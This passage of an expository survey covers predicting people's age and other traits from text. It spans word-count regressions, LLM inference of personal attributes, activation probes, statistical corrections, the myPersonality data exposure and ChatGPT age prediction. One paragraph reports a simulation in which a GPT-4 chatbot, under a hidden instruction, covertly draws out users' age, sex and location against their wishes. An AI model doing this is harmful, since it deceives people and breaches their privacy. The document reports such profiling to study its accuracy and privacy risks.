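Most of the research on confounding by topic concerns gender. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a 2011 study of the 2004 blog corpus, in which features that had predicted gender no longer did so once the researchers accounted for the bloggers' occupations. A smaller study from 2006 compared men and women who wrote the same kind of blog, and found no significant relation between gender and features that earlier research had linked to it. Occupation and genre also vary with age, so some features that seem to indicate age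 may instead reflect the writer's job or the type of text.

The audience also changes how people write and talk. The survey cites evidence that people use more gender-typical language when talking to someone of their own gender. In the Fisher telephone calls, classifiers predicted a caller's gender better when they also used the other caller's gender. On YouTube, a program's gender predictions matched the majority gender of a user's contacts more closely than the user's stated gender. Women on the film site IMDb came to write more like men over time, which the researchers attribute to men's greater prestige there.

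The same person may seem to be 45 in emails to colleagues and 30 in messages to friends. The guessing game could not test this, because it gave each Twitter user a single overall score.

### How models go out of date

A model that works well for the year it was trained on loses accuracy as language changes. Jaidka, Chhaya and Ungar (2018), in *Diachronic degradation of language models*, studied 554 American Twitter users who posted in every year from 2011 to 2015. They trained a separate model on each year's tweets and tested it on every year. The features were 2,000 topics (groups of related words), because 554 people share too little vocabulary for single words to work well.

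The models did best on tweets from the same year as their training data. Gender accuracy fell by roughly 7 to 12 percent on tweets from other years. Age models overestimated people's ages in later tweets and underestimated them in earlier ones. The 2014 lexica by Sap and colleagues were also less accurate on tweets from 2015 than on tweets from 2011.

Shrinkage cannot explain the overestimates. The users were four years older in 2015 than in 2011, and a model whose predictions rise by less than a year for each year of age should have underestimated their ages. Over those four years, their tweets must have grown more like older people's tweets from 2011 faster than the users aged. The researchers could not separate changes in language from changes in what people tweeted about.

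Jaidka and colleagues also conclude that young people's language changes fastest. The 2011 model overestimated the ages of users born between 1992 and 1997 the most and underestimated those of the oldest users, but shrinkage would produce that pattern even if language didn't change. A better comparison holds age constant. The model's error varied considerably from one year's group to the next for people in their late teens and early twenties, but hardly at all for people in their late thirties. With only about 20 users per year of birth, some of this variation may be chance.

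Individual weights changed a great deal between the 2011 and 2015 models. Topics about email and swearing went from raising the predicted age to lowering it, while topics about software did the reverse. The researchers restricted this comparison to users who were between 18 and 41 throughout, to reduce the effect of the sample's ageing. Still, with 2,000 topics and 429 people, weights can change a lot even if language stays the same, as in the example of "grandson" and "granddaughter".

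There is little other evidence on changes over so short a time. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization* (2024) notes that most research on how change affects language models has covered periods of more than ten years, or formal texts such as news and scientific papers. The language in teenagers' posts probably changes faster than the language in those formal texts.

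## Age inference by large language models

Researchers had to collect writers' ages before they could fit the models described so far. A large language model (LLM) can estimate a writer's age without this step. Anyone can paste a person's messages into a chatbot, ask how old the writer is, and get an answer with reasons in seconds.

### Asking instead of fitting

As Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues point out in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024), earlier methods for inferring personal attributes all needed labelled texts from the kind of source they were meant for. An LLM needs only an instruction, because it has learned a great deal about language and the world from its general training. A user can also ask for the writer's income or birthplace in the same prompt, whereas a regression needs new labels and weights for each attribute.

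LLMs can also infer age from indirect facts. An invented example is the comment "I was in ninth grade when the towers fell, and our history teacher just turned on the TV." A word-count regression would probably lower the predicted age, because "grade", "history" and "teacher" are school words. An LLM can combine the date of the attacks, September 2001, with the usual age of American ninth graders, 14 or 15, to infer that the writer was born in about 1986 or 1987 and is about 40 in 2026.

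An LLM can write out the reasoning behind its age estimate, and a reader can check each step, whereas a linear regression can only list the words that changed the predicted age most. However, the written reasoning is also generated text and may not describe how the LLM arrived at its estimate.

### The Reddit profiles of 2023

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) carried out the first broad test of this ability in *Beyond Memorization*. They asked nine LLMs to infer eight attributes from 520 public Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. In one example, a commenter complained about always getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 answered that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

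GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine models. Its first guess was right for 85.5 percent of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2 percent.

| Attribute | Labels | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% |
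| Income | 40 | 62.5% |
| **All** | **1,066** | **85.5%** |

GPT-4's accuracy for age was 78.3 percent (94 of 120 people), lower than its overall accuracy. The overall accuracy was high partly because nearly two thirds of the labels were for sex, location or relationship status, and GPT-4 did well on all three.

The study's most important finding may be how much time and money an LLM saves. The researchers spent about 112 hours labelling the profiles by hand. They estimate that an LLM does the same work about 240 times faster, in less than half an hour, and at a hundredth of the price. An investigator who had the time and money to profile only a few people by hand can now profile thousands.

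The accuracy figures warrant more caution because the Reddit users had not reported their ages. The researchers inferred the age labels from the comments, so the test measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a human reader. If the reader and the model share a stereotype, their shared mistake counts as a correct answer. The researchers did have some extra evidence, since they could see which forum each comment came from and search the web for the harder cases.

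The test also left out people whose age was hard to infer. It counted only labels that the readers were at least fairly certain about, which for age meant 120 of the 520 profiles. The readers rated 44 of those 120 at the lowest level of difficulty, where the text often gives the attribute directly. The researchers also chose forums where people tend to reveal personal details. We should expect an accuracy well below 78 percent for a randomly chosen Reddit user.

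GPT-4 also did well on a test that did not use these labels. It clearly beat all earlier programs on data from the 2018 PAN competition, which was about predicting authors' gender.

An LLM chatbot can also ask its user for more evidence, which a regression cannot do. Staab and colleagues simulated this with GPT-4 playing both the chatbot and the users. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to find out each user's age, sex and location, and the users had instructions not to reveal them. Over 224 conversations with 20 invented users, the chatbot got the age right 49.6 percent of the time.

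### A thousand ChatGPT histories

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested an LLM against self-reported ages. In February 2026 they paid crowdworkers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a survey. They used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to find and remove messages in which people identified themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. After they also dropped people with very few messages, 1,057 users remained.

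They then gave each user's remaining messages to the same model and asked it for the user's age bracket, gender and country. They prompted the model to explain its reasoning in two or three sentences before answering, which made the answers more accurate.

They scored the answers with weighted F1, a version of the F1 score described earlier. Of the users whom the model placed in the 18 to 24 bracket, 60 percent belonged there (precision), and it found 69 percent of the users who were really that age (recall). The F1 for this bracket, which would be low if either number were low, is

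F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.69 / (0.60 + 0.69) = 0.64

Weighted F1 is the average of the groups' F1 scores, with each group counting in proportion to its size.

| Attribute | Always the largest group | Feature-based model | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The feature-based model, XGBoost, adds up the results of many small decision trees. Its features were the frequencies of up to 10,000 words and word pairs, along with measures of style, topic and sentiment. The LLM beat it easily on country but by only 0.03 on age, a gap that could be partly due to chance in a sample this size.

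The comparison is uneven because XGBoost learned each time from the known ages of about 850 users from the same sample, while the LLM had no labels. It is impressive that the LLM did as well without them, but a researcher who already has labelled users could predict age nearly as accurately from word counts.

Inferring age also took much more text than inferring gender or country. Among users whose age bracket the model got right and kept right as it received more messages, the model needed a median of 70 percent of the message history. For gender and country, the median was 5 percent, the smallest share that Zaman and Garimella tested. They removed only messages with explicit self-identification, so local details or the language itself, such as Portuguese for Brazilians, could still reveal a user's country.

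A single conversation may contain too little evidence of age for even a strong model. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used thousands of conversations between chatbots and people who had reported their age. They asked Kimi K2.6, a leading open model, to predict each person's age group. It scored 50.5 percent, while always choosing the most common group, 18 to 34, would have scored 52.8 percent. Kimi chose that group too often. The researchers had switched off its reasoning mode to save computing costs, and it might have done better with reasoning on.

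### Four stereotypes and the missing over-45s

Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the explanations that their model had written and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Technical subjects, such as programming and finance, indicate a man.
- Technical skill indicates someone in a Western country.
- Fluent English without local words indicates an American.
- An interest in current software and trends indicates a young person.

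The errors fit these patterns. The model classified 165 of the 360 women as men, but only 56 of the 697 men as women. It correctly identified the country of 53 percent of the Pakistani users and 75 percent of the Nigerian users. It named a country outside the four in the study in 124 cases, and 113 of those answers were the United States or the United Kingdom.

The failure was most complete for older users:

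| Age bracket | Users | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 389 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 25 to 34 | 424 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 35 to 44 | 185 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 45 and over | 59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model did not identify any users aged 45 or over. This has little effect on weighted F1, because the 59 users in that bracket make up less than 6 percent of the sample. If all four brackets counted equally, the score would be 0.38 instead of 0.51.

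The model's explanations cited older users' interest in technology, such as 3D modelling software, as a sign of youth, but this may not fully account for its errors. The precision and recall figures imply that the model placed only about 20 of the 1,057 users in the "45 or over" bracket. A common bracket is the safest guess when there is little evidence of age, and the model's guesses may have reflected the reasonable assumption that most ChatGPT users are young. The filter probably contributed by removing messages about family roles, since a mention of grandchildren is among the clearest signs of an older writer.

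In India, 212 of the participants also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing histories. The model predicted age best from the ChatGPT messages, with a weighted F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.39 to 0.49 for the other sources. It did not identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over from any of the four sources.

The study used a compressed version of one open model, and the best commercial models may do better. In a small preliminary comparison, accuracy on age rose from 38 percent for a model with 8 billion weights to 51 percent for the one with 70 billion. The crowdworkers were also younger, more technical and more fluent in English than most people in their countries. Older crowdworkers may be unusually hard to recognise as old.

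### Three exam answers and 1,081 sessions

Lee's experiment with three handwritten exam answers about happiness shows how the style of a text can mislead an LLM. In most of the 1,081 sessions, the models had to match three labels (17 and male, 28 and female, 45 and male) to the three answers. In other sessions, they had to estimate each writer's age without labels. Lee counted such an estimate for the 17-year-old as correct if it was within three years of 17 or was a range that included 17.

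| Model | Matching accuracy | Average stated confidence when matching | Free estimates correct for the 17-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0 |

Random matching would score 0.33, so three of the six models did no better than guessing. Free estimation was much harder for every model, including Claude Fable 5, which had almost always matched the answers correctly. In the matching task, a model that can match two of the writers can work out the third by elimination. Most real uses don't provide a list of possible ages.

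The models' confidence was mostly uninformative. DeepSeek V4 was the most confident and the least accurate. Three models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Only Claude Fable 5 tended to be more confident when it was right, though the correlation was weak (0.12). A human who checked only the low-confidence answers would therefore miss many of the errors.

Small changes to the prompt also had large effects. When Lee told Claude Fable 5 that the answers came from a community-college biology final, its accuracy fell from 0.94 to 0.69, even though the prompt still listed the same three ages. A reminder that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.84 but did not help the three weakest models. A regression has no prompt, so it always predicts the same age for the same text.

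After most of the matching sessions, Lee revealed the true ages and asked the model to explain its choices. Stereotypes or stereotyping came up in 68 of DeepSeek V4's 114 explanations, far more often than in any other model's, although DeepSeek V4 had been the least accurate. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence of good judgement, and the 600 explanations in Zaman and Garimella's study call for caution for the same reason. The four stereotypes in that study are believable mainly because the errors follow the same pattern.

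Lee tested only three atypical texts, all on one topic and in one language, so the results cannot show how often LLMs misjudge people's ages. The 1,081 sessions show clearly how the models handle these texts, but not how they would handle others. Even an ideal estimator would misjudge the 17-year-old's age if most people who write such an answer are adults. Lee also did not give the task to human readers, who might have made the same mistake.

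### Reading age from a model's activations

An LLM's internal computations may contain information about a user's age even if its replies never mention it. As the model processes a conversation, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word. Researchers can test for information about age by fitting a linear probe, the same weighted sum as before with activations in place of word frequencies. The weights are fitted to conversations with users of known age, so this method again needs labels. The calculation is much like the earlier regressions on neural representations, but the aim is to find out what a chatbot's activations contain about its user.

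Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found such linear patterns for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. They describe the patterns as an internal "User Model". Probes for these attributes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time in one of the chatbots, Llama-2-Chat.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested how much of this accuracy a simple text classifier could match. Using only the words and short phrases in the conversations, the classifier reached 92 to 98 percent, so the difference from the probes could be due to chance. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, and with clues this obvious, a high score cannot show whether the chatbot has an internal picture of its user. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations from a different chatbot, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, another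 case of domain shift.

Most of the other probe studies also used artificial users. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025), for example, used 2,500 synthetic dialogues in which users stated their gender, race and class. Scores were much lower on real conversations. Neplenbroek and colleagues fitted probes to two open models, Gemma and Llama, to predict age and other attributes. The probes usually beat guessing in some layers, but not by much. Even when the researchers reduced the task to two groups of equal size, the best F1 was only around 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

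Probes can also estimate age in years. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this from a small sample of a model's internal state. Their MAE was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for giving everyone the median age. This 42 percent reduction is about the same as the 2014 word lexicon achieved on Facebook. But the 300 authors came from the synthetic data set by Yukhymenko and colleagues, who told LLMs to write comments that strongly reflected invented profiles. Real people's writing is probably less typical of their age.

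A probe shows that information about age is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers can change the activations and see whether the model's answers change. The forum post *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* (2025) describes such an experiment on a small Llama model. Pushing the activations towards the user's true age group made the model more accurate when asked for the user's age, and pushing them the other way made it less accurate. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy that answers depend on these patterns, at least in one small model.

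Stereotypes can also affect what a chatbot infers about its user. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined how chatbots respond to stereotypical hints, such as a user's liking for the mall as a hint of adolescence. It also found that when the user was a child, two of the models miscalculated the year of birth and so treated the child as a teenager.

### Gains over word counts, and shared errors

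The main advantage of LLMs is that they can reasonably guess almost any attribute without labelled data. How much they improve on word counts depends on the attribute. Text contains many factual clues to an author's country, which an LLM can recognise but a small training sample may not cover. It contains fewer clues to age, and where people of 35 and 55 write alike, knowing more facts about the world does not help to distinguish them.

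Labelled data can still matter more than the choice of model. In the 2026 blog study, a Llama model predicted bloggers' ages far less accurately than the 2014 word lexicon when simply prompted, but far more accurately after fine-tuning on labelled bloggers. Larger models would probably do better with prompting alone, but a researcher with thousands of labelled texts has little reason to rely on it.

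LLMs also share the main errors of word-count regression. They place older people in younger groups, do poorly with little text, and misjudge people who don't write in the way typical of their group. Llama classified women as men because they wrote about programming, just as the regression lowered the 28-year-old teacher's predicted age because she wrote about school. A regression learns these associations from a training set that the researcher chose, and the researcher can inspect the weights of a word-count model. An LLM learns them from its general training, and its explanations don't reliably show which associations it used.

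An LLM can guess writers' ages without age labels, but checking how accurate the guesses are, and for which people they are wrong, still requires a sample of writers whose ages are known.

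## Using predicted demographics in social science

Social scientists usually predict ages to describe groups, such as the residents of a county or the audience of a health campaign, rather than to learn the age of a particular Twitter user. Individual errors would do little harm if they cancelled out across the group, but many don't, because the regression shrinks predictions toward the mean age.

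### Why researchers want predicted ages

Researchers can collect many social media posts at little cost, but most posts come without the writer's age. When Morgan-Lopez and colleagues did their study, Twitter's analytics gave the gender and interests of an account's followers but not their ages. Such tools also missed people who discussed a health campaign without following its account.

Researchers need to know people's ages because many other traits vary with age, including health and, as Sap and colleagues note, personality. If people in one county tweet more about illness than people in another, it may be because those in the first county are older. Social media users are also younger than the general population, so an average across them mostly describes young adults.

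### Reweighting a sample to match the census

The standard remedy for an unrepresentative sample is post-stratification. The researcher sorts the sample into groups and gives each person a weight, which is the group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Here is an invented town whose council wants to know how many residents support a new bus line:

| Age group | Share of sample | Share of town (census) | Weight | Support the bus line |
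|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 60% | 20% | 0.33 | 20% |
| 30 to 64 | 30% | 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 65 and over | 10% | 20% | 2 | 70% |

Without weights, support is 0.6 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 70 = 31 percent. With weights, each group counts according to its share of the town, and support is 0.2 × 20 + 0.6 × 40 + 0.2 × 70 = 42 percent. The method assumes that people in the sample resemble others of their age in the town. If 70-year-olds who use Twitter ride the bus less than other 70-year-olds, weighting by age will not correct for the difference.

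The method also requires each person's group, and predicted ages put too few people in the oldest and youngest groups. Suppose the true ages in a population are normally distributed around 40 with a standard deviation of 15 years, so 4.8 percent of people are over 65. Least-squares predictions that correlate with true age at 0.742 have a standard deviation of 0.742 × 15 = 11.1 years, so only 1.2 percent of them are above 65.

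A perfectly representative sample from this population needs no correction, so every weight should be 1. But a researcher who relies on the predicted ages will underestimate the share of people over 65 in the sample, and will give each person predicted to be over 65 a weight of nearly 4. If the prediction errors are also normally distributed, the group predicted to be over 65 includes only about one in six of the people who really are, and more than a third of its members are younger.

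### A test on 2,041 counties

In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) tried post-stratification on the tweets of 6.06 million people in 2,041 US counties. They predicted each person's age with the lexicon by Sap and colleagues, and used similar models for gender, income and education.

The median age in a county averaged 39.3 in the census but 22.1 in the predictions. Survey figures from the Pew Research Center implied a median of about 28.8 for Twitter users nationally. Nearly 7 years of the 17-year gap between the census and the predictions may therefore be prediction error rather than a real difference between Twitter users and other people. Some of those 7 years could still reflect a real age difference, since Pew's age groups start at 18 and the Twitter sample probably included teenagers.

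Giorgi and colleagues then used each county's tweets to predict its death rates from heart disease and suicide, its average life satisfaction, and the share of adults in poor or fair health. Weights that make the Twitter users more representative should improve these predictions, but weights based on predicted age made them worse. The average correlation with the official figures fell from 0.640 without weights to 0.487 with them, and the correlation for life satisfaction fell from 0.445 to 0.239.

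The researchers attribute the problem to shrinkage and small groups. Some counties had only about 100 users to divide among 11 age groups, so a few people could get very large weights.

To undo the shrinkage, they stretched the predicted ages until their distribution matched Pew's. Suppose Pew finds that a certain share of Twitter users are between 30 and 50, and the same share of predictions, counting up from the youngest, falls between 21 and 27. A prediction of 24, the midpoint of the second range, becomes 40, the midpoint of the first. This raised the average correlation from 0.487 to 0.587. Merging age groups with fewer than 100 users raised it further, to 0.636, still no better than using no weights. Weighting by income, with or without education, gave the best results, at about 0.68.

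Stretching the predictions corrects the size of each age group, but it still leaves people in the wrong groups. In the example with normally distributed ages, if we stretched the predictions until 4.8 percent of them were above 65, only about 43 percent of the people in that group would really be over 65.

### Predicted age as an outcome

Researchers can use predicted ages for post-stratification or as variables in regressions. In a regression, the effect of prediction errors depends on the role age plays.

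Suppose a researcher uses predicted age as the outcome to test whether one forum's members are older than another's. The true average ages are 35 and 45, and the model is the one from the example above, with an average age of 40 and an r² of 0.55. If the predictions depend on the forum only through age, they average 37.25 and 42.75, so the 10-year gap appears to be 5.5 years.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that, in general, the analysis is valid if the prediction errors average zero at every value of the explanatory variable, but that this is rarely true. In the forum example, the predictions are 2.25 years too high in one forum and 2.25 years too low in the other. If the model had included the forum as a feature and been fitted by plain least squares to members of both, the errors would have averaged zero in each forum and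 the estimated gap between them would have been correct.

Errors can also create a difference where none exists. Since men tend to sound older than they are, a model that doesn't account for gender could predict higher ages for a forum's men than for its women, even when their ages are the same. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025) describes the same problem for forest cover estimated from satellite images, where the errors are often related to the variable whose effect researchers are studying.

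Even a highly accurate classifier can produce misleading results when its labels are used in a regression. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined a program that labels online comments as toxic and agrees with human annotators 92 percent of the time. When they used the program's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, other things being equal, but they found no detectable relationship when they used the human labels.

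### Predicted age as an explanation or a control

In a least-squares regression with one explanatory variable and random errors, measurement error can only weaken an effect. With several variables, it can bias the estimate in either direction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore call it a misconception that measurement error can only weaken an effect, though many researchers believe this and conclude that any effect they find must be real.

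When predicted age is the only explanatory variable in a regression, it may do better than this belief implies. Statisticians distinguish classical error, where the measurement equals the truth plus noise, from Berkson error, where the truth equals the measurement plus noise. Classical error makes the estimated slope too small, while Berkson error leaves it right on average. TeBlunthuis and colleagues set Berkson error aside for classifiers because it would require predictions to vary less than the true values, which they find hard to imagine. But predicted ages do vary less than true ages, and a person's true age equals the least-squares prediction plus an error that is uncorrelated with the prediction.

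If people make 0.1 more doctor's visits a year for each year of age, a regression on predicted age will also give 0.1, provided that the model suits this population and the words are linked to doctor's visits only through age. Stretching the predictions to match the true spread of ages helps when estimating the sizes of age groups, but here it would lower the estimate to 0.074 if the correlation between predicted and true age is 0.742.

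Using predicted age as a control is riskier. Suppose older people drink more tea and see doctors more often, but tea has no effect on doctor visits. Controlling for true age would remove the spurious association between tea and doctor visits. If tea drinking and age have a correlation of 0.5, controlling for predicted age removes only about half of that association, because the predictions miss 45 percent of the variance in age, and the rest looks like an effect of tea.

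Collecting more data doesn't help, since the estimate converges to the wrong value. Fong and Tyler (2020), in *Machine Learning Predictions as Regression Covariates*, add that a regression understates the uncertainty in its estimates if it ignores prediction error. An imperfect control for age doesn't bias the estimate if the variable of interest is unrelated to age, as in an experiment that assigns tea at random.

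### Predicted age for sorting people into groups

Morgan-Lopez and colleagues published a full count of their best model's mistakes on 635 test users, so we can work out what happens when researchers compare predicted age groups:

| Predicted age | Really 13 to 17 | Really 18 to 24 | Really 25 or older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 17 | 155 | 53 | 11 | 219 |
| 18 to 24 | 42 | 239 | 17 | 298 |
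| 25 or older | 9 | 35 | 74 | 118 |

Suppose that 40 percent of the teenagers, 20 percent of the middle group and 10 percent of the oldest group saw a health campaign. If the same people were grouped by predicted age, the figures would be about 34, 22 and 15 percent. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups falls from 30 points to 18 because each predicted group includes people who belong in the others. Zhang finds in *How Using Machine Learning Classification as a Variable in Regression* that predicted categories generally weaken estimates in this way.

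This calculation assumes that misclassified people behave like others of their true age. A 24-year-old who tweets like a teenager may also follow the accounts that teenagers follow, and the gap would then shrink less.

The predicted group sizes are much closer to the truth. The model puts 219 people in the youngest group, which really has 206, and 118 in the oldest, which has 102. It puts a quarter of the users in the wrong group, but most of these mistakes cancel out. They might not cancel out in a sample with a different mix of ages.

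### Circular tests of language and age

Ages predicted from people's language are unsuitable for studying how that same language varies with age. In a group of people who are all 40, some will write "like" more often than others. In the model from the earlier table, each additional use per 1,000 words lowers the predicted age by half a year. Someone who uses "like" 12 times per 1,000 words is therefore predicted to be five years younger than someone who uses it twice, if their other words are the same. A researcher who plots "like" against predicted age will find that its use declines with age, even though everyone in the group is the same age.

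Removing "like" from the model does not solve the problem, because people who write "like" a lot also tend to use other words that lower the predicted age. The same problem affects any other measure calculated from the text, such as its mood or complexity. For example, anger words lowered the predicted age in the 2011 model, so calm writers would tend to get higher predicted ages even if age and anger were unrelated.

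The county study may have a milder form of this problem. Giorgi and colleagues gave more weight to people whose words suggested they were older, then averaged the frequencies of those same words. This would exaggerate how often the county's older residents use them. A test of how language varies with age needs ages from another source, ideally self-reported.

### Correcting with a few true ages

TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that had classified texts automatically. Most reported how accurate the classifier was, but only one corrected its results for the errors. The best corrections require a validation sample, a group of people whose true ages the researcher finds out. With Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues' *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the researcher measures the average error in this sample and subtracts it from the result for everyone:

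corrected average = average prediction for everyone - average of (prediction - true age) in the validation sample

Suppose a model predicts an average age of 28.0 for 10,000 users. A researcher surveys 200 others from the same population, whose predicted ages average 28.4 and whose true ages average 33.4. The predictions are 5 years too low on average, so the corrected average for the 10,000 users is 33.0.

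The 200 true ages alone would have given an estimate of 33.4, but with more uncertainty. If true ages have a standard deviation of 15 years and r is 0.742, the 95 percent margin of error is 2.1 years for the survey alone and 1.4 years with the predictions. The researcher would have to survey more than 400 people to reach 1.4 years without the predictions.

The gain is much smaller for rare groups. For the share of people over 65 in the earlier example, the margin falls only from about 3.0 to 2.9 percentage points, because the predictions place so few of those people in the correct age group.

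According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), the method assumes that the people with and without known ages come from the same population, that the features are available for everyone, and that the model was trained on other people's data. If the researcher fits the model to the same 200 people, its errors on them will look too small, and so will the margin of error. A published lexicon avoids this problem unless the people were in its training data.

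Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, is for predicted outcomes. The researcher decides each person's probability π of being in the validation sample, and can give older-sounding users a higher one. Each person in the sample then gets a corrected value:

corrected age = prediction + (true age - prediction) / π

Everyone else keeps their prediction. If π is 0.01, a person with a predicted age of 30 and a true age of 35 gets a corrected age of 530. That person represents a hundred people, and the averages and regression slopes are still correct even though the individual value is absurd. In a test on misinformation, a language model's labels were 78 percent accurate, and 95 percent confidence intervals based on them alone contained the true value less than 1 percent of the time. With 100 expert labels and the correction, the intervals contained it 96 percent of the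 time.

The method assumes that the true ages are accurate, that the researcher has all the texts from the start, and that π is known and never zero. The last condition is harder to meet for age than for misinformation. An expert can label any document, but a Twitter user can ignore a question about their age. If older users ignore it more often, π is no longer what the researcher chose. Song and colleagues warn that when a value affects whether it is missing, every method they tested gives biased results, even one that uses only the true labels.

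To correct a regression that controls for a predicted variable, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, run it three times. Suppose that tea seems to add 0.26 doctor's visits in the large sample when we control for predicted age. In the validation sample, tea seems to add 0.28 visits when we control for predicted age and 0.03 when we control for true age. The corrected effect is 0.26 + (0.03 - 0.28) = 0.01. The method works however bad the predictions are, but the validation sample must be random or drawn with known probabilities.

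Giorgi and colleagues stretched the distribution of predicted ages, which does not require knowing any individual's true age. The method assumes that the true age distribution of the platform's users is known and that the predictions rank people correctly by age, but the ranking is only roughly correct.

### Does a public post imply consent?

An ethics board exempted the county study from full review because it used public data and posed little or no risk to individuals. The argument for the exemption is that anyone may read a public tweet and researchers can't ask six million people for permission. But someone who tweets about a school trip has agreed to let people read about the trip, which is different from letting a program combine years of tweets to estimate their age and income.

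People also can't control everything that reveals their age. Some of the birthday tweets that Morgan-Lopez and colleagues used came from other people, so a user's age could enter the data without the user mentioning it. In a 2013 paper about Facebook likes, Kosinski and Stillwell warned that companies and governments could infer private traits "without obtaining their individual consent and without them noticing". A person's consent to having their posts read is therefore a weak basis for profiling them, whatever the law allows.

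### What became of the myPersonality data

The Facebook data behind the 2014 lexica came from users of the myPersonality app who had agreed to share it. David Stillwell created the app in 2007 and later ran it with Michal Kosinski. According to the *myPersonality Project website* (Stillwell and Kosinski, 2015), six million people took one of the app's questionnaires, and about 40 percent of them agreed to donate their Facebook data to research. The app closed in 2012, but its creators kept sharing anonymised data with other academics.

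SC Magazine reported that more than 280 people from nearly 150 institutions had registered for access to the data. In 2018, a *New Scientist* investigation found that a working username and password had been on a public website for four years. According to the Daily Dot, the exposed data included 22 million status updates from 150,000 people, along with the age, gender and personality scores of 4.3 million. The names had been removed, but the investigation found that enough personal detail remained to re-identify people.

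Stillwell and Kosinski stopped sharing the data in April 2018. Facebook suspended the app that month and banned it in August. Archibong (2018), in *An Update on Our App Investigation*, wrote that Facebook banned the app because its creators had refused an audit and had shared data with researchers and companies under limited protections. Facebook said it would notify about four million people.

KSL's *Facebook bans quiz app, pulls its security app over privacy* reports that Stillwell denied refusing an audit. He told Fleishman (2018), for *Facebook Bans Second App Ever Over Privacy Issues*, that users had given all necessary consents. He and Kosinski say they never shared any user's data for commercial purposes, but SC Magazine reports that they offered data sets to advertisers through a company.

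The ban did not affect the lexica, which contain only words and weights. In 2019, Giorgi and colleagues used the age lexicon on millions of Twitter users. Most of these users had presumably never taken the quiz, so even full consent from the people in the training data would not have covered them.

### Averages and individual labels

Researchers often argue that aggregate estimates do less harm than individual ones. Someone can use a list of usernames with predicted ages to pick out a teenager or an elderly person to defraud, which isn't possible with a county's average age. Giorgi and colleagues accordingly released county-level word frequencies and no individual estimates.

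The usual reply is that someone must first make predictions about individuals. Giorgi and colleagues had to estimate the age and income of six million people to calculate their weights. A file of such estimates can leak or be used for another purpose, as happened with the myPersonality data. Deleting the file after the analysis reduces this risk, but outsiders have to trust that the researchers deleted it.

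A researcher can use linear regression to estimate a group's average age without calculating an age for any individual. The model multiplies each word frequency by a fixed weight and adds the results, so applying it to the group's average word frequencies gives the same answer as averaging everyone's predicted ages. This does not work for the share of people over 65 or for post-stratification weights, which require an age group for each person.

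## Age prediction as a gate on online services

A researcher can get useful results for a whole county even if many of the individual age predictions are wrong. But an online service that treats minors differently from adults has to make a decision about each account, usually just whether the user is under 18. OpenAI has used an age prediction model to make this decision for ChatGPT users since January 2026, and the model can use the topics of their conversations as evidence.

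The industry uses "age assurance" as an umbrella term for such checks. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* distinguishes traditional age verification from age estimation, which uses a face or an email address, and from age inference, which uses a person's behaviour on the service. OpenAI calls its age inference "age prediction".

### From a lawsuit to ChatGPT for Teens

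OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was building its age-prediction system. A few weeks earlier, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache*, 2025). In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that verified adults would soon be able to create erotica with ChatGPT. Age prediction was therefore intended both to protect teenagers and to free adults from restrictions meant for teenagers.

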